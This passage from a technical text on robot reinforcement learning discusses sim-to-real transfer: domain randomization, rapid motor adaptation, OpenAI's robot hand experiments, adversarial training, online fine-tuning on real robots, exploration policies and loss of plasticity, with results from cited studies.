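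Retraining the LSTM policy with one kind of variation removed at a time lowered its success on the real arm from 89% to 64% with fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Varying the timing mattered more than varying the masses, which fits the experience with Minitaur.

### Rapid motor adaptation

An LSTM has to discover by trial and error how to identify its world while it is also learning the task. Kumar, Fu and colleagues separated these two problems in *RMA* (2021), which introduced *rapid motor adaptation* on a small quadruped:

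1. In simulation, one network compresses the true physical values, such as payload, friction and motor strength, into a short list of numbers z. The policy receives z along with its normal observation, and reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
2. A second network, the adaptation module, receives only the robot's recent states and actions, covering about half a second. It learns to predict z by minimising ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is its prediction.
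3. On the robot, the policy uses ẑ in place of z, and the adaptation module keeps updating it as the robot walks.

This resembles the teacher-student training used for robots with cameras, except that the adaptation module learns to reproduce a description of the world instead of the teacher's actions. The module doesn't have to recover the actual mass or friction. For example, a heavier robot with proportionally stronger motors moves like the original, so the same actions suit both and z doesn't need to distinguish them.

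The module can detect only what has already affected the robot's movement. For example, it can't detect ice until a foot slips, and by then the robot may be falling.

*In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2022) applied the method to a robot hand. In simulation, a version trained without randomized physics did much worse, especially in conditions outside the training range.

### OpenAI's robot hand

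The best-known demonstrations of domain randomization used a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues used PPO to train the hand to turn a block to a series of requested orientations. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one goal, or reached 50 goals in a row.

| Training worlds | Median goals reached on the real hand (10 trials) |
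|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No randomized physics | 2 |
| No added effects that the simulator lacks, such as delay | 2 |
| No randomization | 0 |

In these trials, motion capture located the block very accurately, so the effect of adding sensor noise during training was unclear. When cameras located the block, training without the noise reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

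Randomization made training take far longer. The hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in a single world and about 100 years to do equally well in the randomized ones. On OpenAI's computers, the first took an hour and a half and the second took 50 hours. The real hand still did far worse than the simulated one, which reached a median of 50 goals.

Without memory, the median on the real hand was 3.5 instead of 13. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran those trials at different times on a robot that kept breaking, so part of the difference may come from repairs. In simulation without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast, which suggests that memory helps by letting the policy identify the world it is in. As more direct evidence, the LSTM's internal state after five seconds of handling a block was enough to predict whether the block was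 larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

When the group ran the 2018 policy again a year later, its median score fell from 13 to 2. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) attributes the drop to changes in the hand and the set-up. People had tuned the original randomization ranges manually over months, and those ranges evidently no longer suited the robot.

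### Widening the ranges automatically

Akkaya and colleagues therefore let the training program set the ranges, a method they call *automatic domain randomization*. Training starts in a single world based on measurements of the real hand, so every range has zero width. The program then repeats the following steps alongside ordinary training:

1. Pick one parameter at random and set it to the lower or upper end of its range. Draw all the others from their current ranges.
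2. Run the policy in that world and record how many goals it reaches.
3. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inward.

The worlds become harder only as the policy improves. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the Rubik's Cube weighed between 36 and 158 grams. In simulated tests, widening these ranges gradually worked much faster than training on similarly wide fixed ranges from the start.

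On the block task, Akkaya and colleagues trained one policy with the old manual ranges and another with automatic ones, using the same computing power for two weeks. In simulation, the manual policy did slightly better, averaging 42.5 goals to the automatic policy's 40.5. On the real hand, the manual policy averaged 2.7 goals and the automatic policy averaged 13.3. The automatic ranges were, by their measure, on average at least 1.6 times as wide as the manual ones. A policy trained for months on still wider ranges averaged 32 goals on the real hand.

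For the Rubik's Cube, existing software computed the moves and the hand had to carry them out. Each test used the same sequence of 26 face rotations and 17 turns of the whole cube. Every policy had ten trials, and cameras always tracked the cube's position and orientation.

| Training | How the policy got the angles of the faces | Completed half the sequence | Completed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
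| Manual ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Sensors inside the cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Cameras | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The hand completed the full sequence in 2 of 10 trials, a success rate with a 95% interval of 6% to 51%. Training took roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the hand never completed the sequence when it relied on cameras alone. The project's results are much stronger evidence that varying the simulation over wide ranges helped than that the hand could solve a cube reliably.

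Randomizing appearance was also essential. The network that estimated the cube's pose from camera images was trained on rendered ones. When the lighting, textures and camera positions never varied in training, its average orientation error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. When they varied, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested in simulation whether the policy adapts. Over 10,000 trials, the first turn of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. Erasing the policy's memory partway through temporarily slowed it again. Disabling a random joint sharply raised the failure rate, which then gradually fell. The timings include only trials that reached 50 turns. Otherwise, trials in the hardest worlds would have dropped out early, and even a policy that never adapted would have appeared to speed up.

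### A quadruped trained in eleven minutes

Randomized training no longer requires OpenAI's resources. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree Go2 quadruped with PPO on one consumer graphics card. They ran 8,192 simulated robots in parallel and finished 250 million steps in about 11 minutes.

One experiment compared two policies on a wet vinyl sheet. Both had trained with varied body masses and lengths, but one had also trained with friction coefficients from 0.6 to 1.0, while the other had trained only at 1.0. The robot fell in none of ten trials with the policy trained on varied friction and in three of ten with the other. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. On carpet, the two policies performed about equally well.

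In an indoor facility that imitates the Moon's surface, a robot using a policy trained without any randomization walked well on flat ground but fell in nine of ten trials on the side of a slope. With a policy trained on slopes of up to 20°, the robot either crossed or stopped partway and stood still. Naik and colleagues suspect that this second policy learned to stop in simulation to avoid the penalty for falling.

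The slope result is clear, but the policy that fell had trained only on flat ground. The result shows the value of training on the terrain a robot will meet, which is simpler than protecting a policy against unknown errors in the simulator's physics.

### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) asked when domain randomization must work, in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They compare the policy that has the highest average return over a set of simulated worlds with the best possible policy for the real one. Their main result rests on three assumptions:

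- The real world is one of the simulated worlds.
- In every world, the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited number of steps on average.
- Training finds the best policy with memory.

Under these conditions, the return lost over an episode of H steps grows at most roughly in proportion to √H. The loss per step therefore approaches zero as episodes get longer, without any training on the real robot. If the worlds are easy to tell apart, the loss grows more slowly, as a power of log H.

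A policy with memory can learn about its world while it acts. Suppose one such policy loses at most g points in each of M equally likely worlds, compared with the best policy for that world. The policy with the highest average return then loses at most g points on average, so its losses across the M worlds add up to at most M·g. None of these losses can be negative, so its loss in the real world is at most M·g, even if it loses nothing in the others.

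With M = 1,000 worlds and g = 1, the policy could lose up to 1,000 points in the real world and still have the best average.

Real robots also violate the assumptions behind this training method. A robot hand that drops a cube can't pick it up again, and a humanoid that falls may break, so neither can safely test how slippery something is. The real world also never exactly matches any of the simulated ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their hand could turn a ball only a few times in a row, perhaps because they hadn't randomized the parameters that govern rolling. The corners of the block also sometimes caught in a screw hole that was missing from the simulated hand, and varying the simulated masses and friction coefficients can't reproduce that effect.

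### A quadruped that did not need randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train policies for a Laikago quadruped in a single simulated world, and the real robot walked, trotted and paced (swinging the two legs on the same side together) without further training. An earlier project with the same type of robot, *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, had to adapt its policies on the hardware even after training them in randomized simulation.

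Xie and colleagues traced the difference to giving their policy an estimate of the body's velocity and using soft gains in the joint controllers. When they removed the velocity estimate or made the gains four times as stiff, the policies failed on the robot, with or without randomization. The randomized versions trained with masses within 20% of normal and delays of up to 20 ms, among other variations.

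The table shows how much disturbance three of the pacing policies could bear in simulation without falling, averaged over three training runs.

| Pacing policy | Added mass (kg) | Delay (ms) | Sideways push (N) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With velocity, not randomized | 20 | 17 | 43 | Walked |
| Without velocity, not randomized | 18 | 12 | 22 | Failed |
| Without velocity, randomized | 9 | 38 | 13 | Failed |

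Randomization improved tolerance to delay, which the robot didn't need because its actual delay was under 4 ms. Tolerance to added mass halved, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. Training with random sideways pushes didn't help either. The robot was falling sideways because the policy lacked a good measure of sideways speed, which training in more simulated worlds did not provide.

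The gains also mattered, because they determine how closely a joint follows its target angle. With soft gains, the joint never quite reaches the target, so the target works more like a command to push with a certain force. With stiff gains, the real robot sometimes kicked backward into the air, because its joints followed their targets closely even when the foot hadn't landed yet.

Randomization also reduced speed when the design was sound. A trotting policy trained without randomization reached 1.1 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot, while one trained with it reached 0.9 m/s.

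Randomization did help with a specific problem, delay. Policies trained without delay failed when it exceeded 17 ms. A policy trained with random delays of up to 20 ms, and nothing else randomized, withstood a 32 ms delay in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend finding out which errors matter and randomizing only those.

To avoid damage, they tested the payload and delay limits on the real robot with only one policy per gait. They also expect running and jumping to leave less room for error. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the habit of randomizing every simulation parameter. The results agree well with those on Minitaur, where delays were several times longer and did matter.

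### Random forces instead of random parameters

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, compared several methods on a seven-joint Sawyer arm. The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a puck to a goal, or tilt a plate so that a puck slid to a goal. They trained the policies with TD3 and ran each one on the real arm, 21 times for reaching and pushing and 7 times for sliding.

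One alternative to randomizing parameters was almost embarrassingly simple. At each time step, the simulator added a random force f to the joints and the puck:

mass × acceleration = modelled forces + f

Any error in how a simulator models friction or motors produces a wrong acceleration, which some extra force could also produce. Random forces can therefore imitate errors that nobody anticipated. But these forces were independent at each step and averaged zero, so they poorly imitated a motor that is always too weak.

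The table gives success rates on the real arm, without memory and then with an LSTM.

| Training worlds | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 19% / 0% | 19% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| Randomized parameters | 62% / 14% | 33% / 33% | 0% / 0% |
| Random forces | 86% / 10% | 81% / 38% | 14% / 0% |

When the policy had no memory, random forces did at least as well as randomized parameters on every task. They were also far easier to set up. The team chose ranges for 7 to 13 forces, depending on the task, in a few hours, while choosing ranges for up to 67 parameters took several days.

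The simulated scores help explain the pushing result. Without memory, the policy trained on random forces fell from 100% in simulation to 81% on the arm, and the policy trained on randomized parameters fell from 55% to 33%. Both lost about the same amount in transfer, and nearly all of the difference between them was already present in simulation, so the second policy's lower score on the arm seems to come mostly from a shortfall in training. The comparison is rough because the simulated tests put each policy in the kind of worlds it had trained in, and the worlds with randomized parameters may have been harder.

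On the sliding task, randomized parameters made the policy overly conservative. It always kept the puck on the real plate but never got it to the goal. The policy trained on random forces got the puck to the goal once and dropped it in four of seven runs.

The poor results with memory contradict those of Peng and colleagues and of OpenAI. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of 6 to 8 seconds were too short for a policy to learn about its world. That can't fully explain the reaching results, because the policy with memory and randomized parameters succeeded in 99% of simulated episodes of the same length but 14% of real ones. Memory may also have given the policy another way to overfit. An LSTM processes a whole sequence of observations, and a real sequence may be unlike any simulated one even if each observation is normal on its own.

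They also tested a method that explicitly estimates the simulator's parameters from recent movements and passes them to the policy. Its estimates were off by 11% to 13% of the range, and it failed completely on the robot. So memory can help a great deal, but a policy with memory needs more careful training than one that reacts only to the present.

### Do wider ranges help?

OpenAI's results suggest that wider ranges are better. Hamed and colleagues tested this with four range widths on the simulated tasks described in the previous section. The table gives each parameter as a multiple of its normal value. In the shifted test worlds, every parameter was outside the narrow range.

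| Worlds | Mass | Damping | Motor strength | Friction | Length of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate training | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad training | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive training | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
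| Shifted tests | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.50–2.00 | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

The ranges used in broad and extensive training included all the shifted test worlds, but this training didn't consistently beat narrow or moderate training there. On a task where a finger spins an object, narrow training did well even though every test world lay outside its ranges. In test worlds close to normal, narrow randomization often beat no randomization, but widening it further could undo the gain.

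Hamed and colleagues point out that wider ranges make the task harder to learn and spread experience more thinly. If each parameter is drawn uniformly and independently from the ranges in the table, about 3% of the broad training worlds match the shifted tests in all five parameters, and only about 0.2% of the extensive ones do. A policy can generalise from similar worlds, but one trained on the extensive ranges spent most of its training in worlds unlike any in the test.

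These results show that including the real robot's parameters in the training ranges doesn't guarantee that the policy will work on that robot. They don't refute OpenAI's results, because Hamed and colleagues used fixed ranges and tested only in simulation. OpenAI used automatic domain randomization, which widens a range only once the policy can handle it, and its policies had memory and far more training.

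### Average return and training against an adversary

A policy can also have a good average score and still fail completely in rare worlds. Suppose 2% of the simulated floors are icy. A fast gait scores 100 points on normal floors and 0 on ice, while a careful gait scores 95 everywhere. The fast gait has the higher average, 98 to 95, so training favours it, even though the robot falls every time it walks on ice. Training would favour the careful gait only if more than 5% of the floors were icy.

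The opposite approach is to train for the worst case:

maximise over π the minimum over q of J(π, q)

where q is an *adversary* that disturbs the robot. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, made the adversary a second learning agent. It applies forces to the simulated robot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between the two agents, updating the robot's policy while the adversary stays fixed and then the reverse.

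A trained adversary finds weaknesses that random disturbances would rarely expose. Random pushes mostly cancel out, whereas an adversary can push in the same direction every time, or wait until the robot is standing on one leg. Pinto and colleagues found that, in simulated walking and balancing tasks, policies trained against an adversary coped better with changed masses and friction than policies trained without one. They didn't test the policies on a robot.

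The limit on the adversary's force is hard to set for the same reason as the width of a range. The policy learns little if the limit is too low, but if it is too high, the robot falls whatever it does, so the policy gets no useful signal or learns to barely move. The two agents may also keep adapting to each other's latest behavior without the policy becoming more robust overall.

Random disturbances avoid the contest between the policy and a trained adversary. Akkaya and colleagues adapted the adversarial idea for their robot hand by using networks with random weights to generate the disturbances. Valassakis and colleagues got good results from plain random forces but did not compare them with a trained adversary.

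An adversary can also apply only the disturbances its designers allow. If it can only push the robot's body, for example, it can't prepare the policy for delayed commands.

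## Learning on the real robot after simulation

Engineers usually freeze a policy's weights when they copy it onto the robot, even if it trained in thousands of simulated worlds. A frozen policy with memory can adjust to a heavier load if it practised doing so in training, but it can't learn anything new. On OpenAI's robot hand, for example, a frozen policy would be no better at keeping the block out of the screw hole missing from the simulation on its thousandth attempt than on its first.

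The agent can instead keep learning on the robot, which roboticists call *online fine-tuning*. It learns from the real physics, so it has no simulator errors to exploit. But real experience is hard to collect, and the first updates can make the policy worse.

### What a robot needs in order to learn

A learning robot has to measure its own reward. A simulator can read an object's position from memory, but a real robot needs a sensor for it. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trained a Franka robot arm to push a puck, which they tracked with a depth camera. Lupu and colleagues filmed the Open Ant from above and used printed markers to calculate how far it had moved in the desired direction.

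Somebody also has to put the robot back after each attempt. Lupu and colleagues avoided most of this work by choosing a task in which the rewarded direction reverses when the robot leaves a circle with a radius of 30 cm, so the robot walks back by itself.

Exploration must not damage the robot. The Open Ant has larger motors than it needs, and its joint limits keep the legs from hitting each other. Lupu and colleagues also restricted each knee to a 20° range when the robot learned with SAC.

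Finally, the robot has to learn from little data. A robot that acts fifty times a second collects 180,000 steps in an hour, about 0.1% of what ANYmal's policy needed in simulation. Researchers therefore usually fine-tune with an off-policy algorithm such as SAC.

### Why the policy can get worse at first

Fine-tuning with SAC normally starts with a policy and a critic trained in simulation. Suppose a race car learned in simulation to brake one metre before its parking spot. On a real floor the tyres slip, and the car overshoots. The critic still estimates a high value for braking late, because it worked in the simulator. Each policy update favours the actions with the highest estimates, so it may make the car brake even later. The car then reaches positions and speeds that it rarely encountered in simulation. The critic's estimates are even less reliable there, and the next update depends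 on them.

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "downward spiral". The researchers reproduced it by training a simulated car and then slightly changing its physics. With ordinary SAC, the car's performance fell while the critic's estimates became too high in many situations.

The critic also trains on the new data, so its errors should shrink over time. What matters is whether they shrink before they spoil the policy. Suppose each critic update leaves at most a share q of the previous error. After M critic updates, the critic's remaining error distorts the next policy update by at most

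β · C · qᴹ · e

where β is the policy's learning rate, C is how strongly the policy update depends on the critic, and e is the critic's initial error. If q is 0.9, a single critic update leaves 90% of the error, while twenty leave 12%. Lowering β reduces the useful part of the policy update as much as the distortion, but it also makes the policy change more slowly, which gives the critic a steadier target.

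The formula assumes that errors are small and that the critic's updates converge. It explains why the spiral can happen and suggests ways to stop it, but a real network may not behave this way.

### What kept fine-tuning stable

As and colleagues tested possible remedies in more than 100 training runs on three real robots, repeating each experiment with three seeds.

| Robot | Task | Problem before fine-tuning |
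|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Find, grasp and lift a cube, using small greyscale images | Reached the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it |
| Unitree Go1 quadruped | Walk and turn at commanded speeds | Walked unstably |
| Remote-controlled race car | Park at a goal as quickly as possible | Often overshot the goal |

The remedy that mattered on all three robots was to update the policy less often and with a lower learning rate. As and colleagues made one policy update for every twenty critic updates and set the policy's learning rate to 0.00001. When they updated both networks equally often and with equal learning rates, training became unstable and no robot improved. The robot experiments changed the update frequency and the learning rate together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

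TD3, which already delays its policy updates slightly, had the same problem in simulated tests when the physics changed. Longer delays made it more stable.

Another remedy was a *warm start*, in which the robot runs the simulation-trained policy before real-world learning begins. This fills the replay pool with real experience from a policy that works at least partly. The arm and the quadruped each collected 5,000 steps this way, and the car collected 1,250, about 21 seconds of driving. Without a warm start, the quadruped and the car performed noticeably worse, but the arm still learned well.

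In experiments by As and colleagues, keeping the simulation data also made learning faster and more stable, even without a warm start. The researchers loaded the simulation data into the replay pool, drew half of each training batch from them, and reduced this share to zero over the next five episodes. The critic already fits the simulation data well, so mixing them in makes its training change gradually. But these data contain the errors that fine-tuning is supposed to correct, so if they stayed in the mix permanently, the critic would keep learning the wrong physics.

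Reusing real data from earlier experiments also helped. In a separate test, each robot trained for four rounds and could reuse the real data from previous rounds. All three robots learned better as these data accumulated. When As and colleagues varied the initial share of new data between 10% and 90% on the arm and the car, both robots still learned well. Using more new data early on improved performance but made training less stable.

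With these measures, the arm grasped and lifted the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including time for resets and sending data over the internet. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 episodes. A person still had to reset the robot after every episode.

### Simulator error or the wrong algorithm?

As and colleagues also tested whether SAC caused the poor performance before fine-tuning. They trained PPO on the same three tasks with policy networks of the same size. PPO and SAC performed equally well in simulation, but on the robots both did significantly worse than the SAC policies fine-tuned on the hardware.

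If the problem had been specific to SAC, PPO should have avoided it, so the result is good evidence that switching to PPO would not have been enough. It also shows that much better policies existed for the real robots, and that SAC could find them with real data. For the arm and the car, simulator error is the most plausible explanation. The ways they failed support it, since the simulator was inaccurate in modelling both the contact between gripper and cube and the drifting of tyres.

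As and colleagues conclude that the drop came from the reality gap and not from their choice of algorithm. That conclusion is too strong, partly because equal scores in simulation don't show that either algorithm found the best policy there. Both may have missed a more robust policy that would have scored about the same in mild simulated conditions and much better on the robot. As and colleagues don't report running the fine-tuned policies in the original simulator, which would help test this. If the fine-tuned policies scored higher there than the original ones, both algorithms had missed a better policy in training. If they scored lower, the simulator had given too low a score to behaviour that works on the robot.

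Second, their experiments show that training choices can affect performance on the real robot with little effect on performance in simulation. They trained two policies for the quadruped with the same simulator and the same algorithm, SAC, using 128 randomized worlds at a time for one and 8,192 for the other. The two policies performed similarly in simulation, but the one trained in 128 worlds was less stable on the robot and earned much less reward.

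The quadruped's drop in performance in the main experiments was also partly deliberate. To leave room for improvement, As and colleagues trained it in simulation at forward speeds of up to 0.5 m/s instead of the usual 1.5 m/s, which made the policy less robust. A policy trained in 8,192 worlds without this restriction transferred well and needed no fine-tuning.

### Using the simulator to learn how to explore

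Fine-tuning can also fail because the robot never reaches the situations it needs to learn from. If a simulation-trained policy keeps missing the puck, the robot collects almost no data about pushing it, and a better critic can't make up for that.

Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore used the simulator to train policies for gathering useful data. Their reasoning is that pushing a puck to an exact place requires precise movements, but bumping into it in various ways does not. An inaccurate simulator may be good enough to teach the bumping. Their method has four steps:

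1. In simulation, train a group of policies and a second network, the *discriminator*, which tries to identify from the robot's state which policy is acting.
2. Reward each policy for progress on the task and, once it does reasonably well, also for being easy to identify. This pushes the policies towards different behaviour while keeping them near the task.
3. Freeze these exploration policies and run them on the real robot, choosing one at random each time.
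4. Put their experience into SAC's replay pool, from which SAC learns a separate policy for the task.

In an experiment by Wagenmaker and colleagues, a Franka arm had to push a 75 mm wide puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. Policies trained in simulation failed on the real arm, even though the simulator had randomized the friction and added noise to the observations. The researchers then compared two ways of learning on the robot. The arm failed in all six runs with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the task policy gathered its own data, and succeeded in all six with data from 15 exploration policies. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 900 times. Training took about three hours in simulation and 90 minutes on the robot.

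Fine-tuning on the robot started with only simulation data and phased it out over 3,000 steps, much as in the experiments of As and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed. Simulation data can stabilize the critic, but it doesn't record how the real puck moves when the arm pushes it.

The method also worked in sim-to-sim tests. In one, a robot had to touch a small hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick and earned a reward only when it succeeded. Wagenmaker and colleagues doubled the control frequency and changed the robot's action limits between training and testing. With these changes, the original task policy never touched the ball, so SAC had no reward to learn from. The exploration policies touched it occasionally, which gave SAC enough reward to learn. But most of these policies earned no reward at first, so the researchers had to try many and keep those that did, a search that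 would also take time on a physical robot.

An example shows why exploration can transfer when the task policy doesn't. An agent walks down a corridor for 20 steps. At each step it can stay or leave, and leaving ends the walk with a reward of at most 0.5. If the agent stays to the end, it may find a prize worth 1. The prize is there 25% of the time in the simulator and 75% of the time in reality. In the simulator, leaving is better (0.5 against 0.25), so the trained policy leaves immediately. In reality, the agent should stay, but it can learn this only by reaching the end. An agent that chooses at random stays for all 20 steps about once in a million attempts, but one trained in simulation to visit the whole corridor gets there on its first attempt, because the simulator is wrong only about the prize.

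Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in cases like this, the number of real episodes needed to learn with exploration policies grows as a power of the episode length H, while ordinary transfer with random exploration can need exponentially many. But the proof offers little practical guidance. In their version of the corridor, it requires the simulated and real probabilities to differ by at most 1/(8192·H) at each step, which is about 0.0006% for 20 steps. The bound on the number of episodes also grows at least as fast as H¹⁶, which is larger than 2ᴴ until H exceeds about 100. The experiments are much stronger evidence for the method, although only one used a real robot.

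### Learning to walk without a simulated policy

Learning from scratch on a robot removes simulator error, so any remaining failure must come from the learning algorithm, its settings, or the hardware. Besides testing how well simulation ranked the Open Ant's policies, Lupu and colleagues trained the robot from scratch with SAC and SARSA(λ). SARSA(λ) is a much older on-policy algorithm that estimates the value of each action on a short list, in this case eight hand-designed leg movements lasting half a second each. SAC chose joint angles directly, about eight times a second.

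Each algorithm had five trials of 80 minutes, and SAC had another five on a cheaper version of the robot. With SARSA(λ), the robot learned to walk at 2 to 4 cm/s within about an hour in every trial. With SAC, it also learned to walk in every trial and moved around more. SAC gathers about 40,000 steps in 80 minutes, a tenth of the number each policy in the ranking test had used in simulation.

SAC learned poorly on the robot until Lupu and colleagues multiplied the reward by 100, after which it learned consistently. The original reward was the distance covered in the desired direction, so a robot walking at 4 cm/s earned only about 0.005 per step, if distance is in metres. SAC's entropy bonus can easily outweigh such a small reward, which leaves the agent little reason to stop moving randomly. The robot and the floor were the same with both rewards, so physics can't explain the failure.

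Lupu and colleagues still used a simulator in these experiments to compare 100 combinations of settings for SARSA(λ), with ten seeds each, and to check the reward scale for SAC with 30 seeds. At 80 minutes per run, the SARSA(λ) search alone would have taken 55 days of continuous walking on the real robot. An imperfect simulator can evidently be useful for choosing a learning algorithm's settings, even when the robot doesn't use a policy trained in it.

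The hardware also caused problems. The robot wore holes in its feet until Lupu and colleagues fitted rubbery 3D-printed socks. Walking on a wooden floor produced fine dust, which changed the friction during training. A leg broke in one trial and took ten minutes to repair. Vibration loosened a power connector and interrupted communication with the motors. On the cheaper version, a knee motor overheated and shut down about 30 minutes into a stress test. People also had to stop the robot and untangle its cables, more often with SAC than with SARSA(λ). To reduce wear, Lupu and colleagues shortened SAC's initial period of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or from ten minutes to four.

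The Open Ant needs only modest supervision and repair during training because it is small, sturdy and built from about $2,200 of parts. A full-sized humanoid that fell as often would need far more of both.

### Networks that stop learning

Ideally, a robot would keep learning for as long as it is in use, because its parts wear down or get replaced and it moves onto different floor surfaces. But a neural network can gradually lose its ability to learn, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. A network with this problem struggles to relearn good behaviour even with plenty of data, whereas a policy that loses good behaviour early in fine-tuning may still recover it.

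Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using the simulated ant on which the Open Ant is modelled. They trained it to walk with PPO and changed the coefficient of friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps, choosing values from 0.02 to 2. The best way to walk depends on the friction, so the agent had to adapt each time. Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse.

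PPO also failed when the friction stayed constant. It improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Dohare and colleagues point out that researchers usually stop such experiments at around 3 million steps, which would explain why they rarely notice the problem.

Most of the network's units had become *dormant*, meaning they were almost never active. When a unit of the kind used here outputs zero for every input, the training signal through it is also zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. The weights elsewhere in the network had grown large, which tends to slow learning.

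Part of the problem came from Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the first average, and its square has a weight of 0.001 in the second. If a large gradient arrives after a long run of tiny ones, the step is therefore 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times the normal size. Setting both weights to 0.01 reduces this to 0.1 times. PPO performed considerably better with this change, but still got worse after the friction changed a few times.

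Dohare and colleagues also tried penalising large weights. This largely preserved the ant's ability to learn, but the penalty had to be so strong that it kept the agent from finding better ways to walk. They preferred *continual backpropagation*, which combines a weaker penalty with regular replacement of the least useful units. Each replacement unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't immediately change the policy's output. In the ant's network, this replaced about one unit per layer every 40 updates. The ant adapted to new friction with little or no loss of plasticity, and with constant friction it kept improving throughout the 50 million steps.

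These experiments ran entirely in simulation and lasted much longer than typical fine-tuning. At fifty steps a second, a robot would have to walk continuously for more than four and a half days to take 20 million steps, whereas As and colleagues retrained their arm in about ten minutes. Dohare and colleagues expect loss of plasticity to matter less when a network adapts to only a few new tasks, and they note that a large replay pool can hide it. But a policy from simulation has already trained for millions of steps before it reaches the robot, so it may have lost some plasticity. As and colleagues' robots still improved, so any such loss did not prevent short-term fine-tuning.
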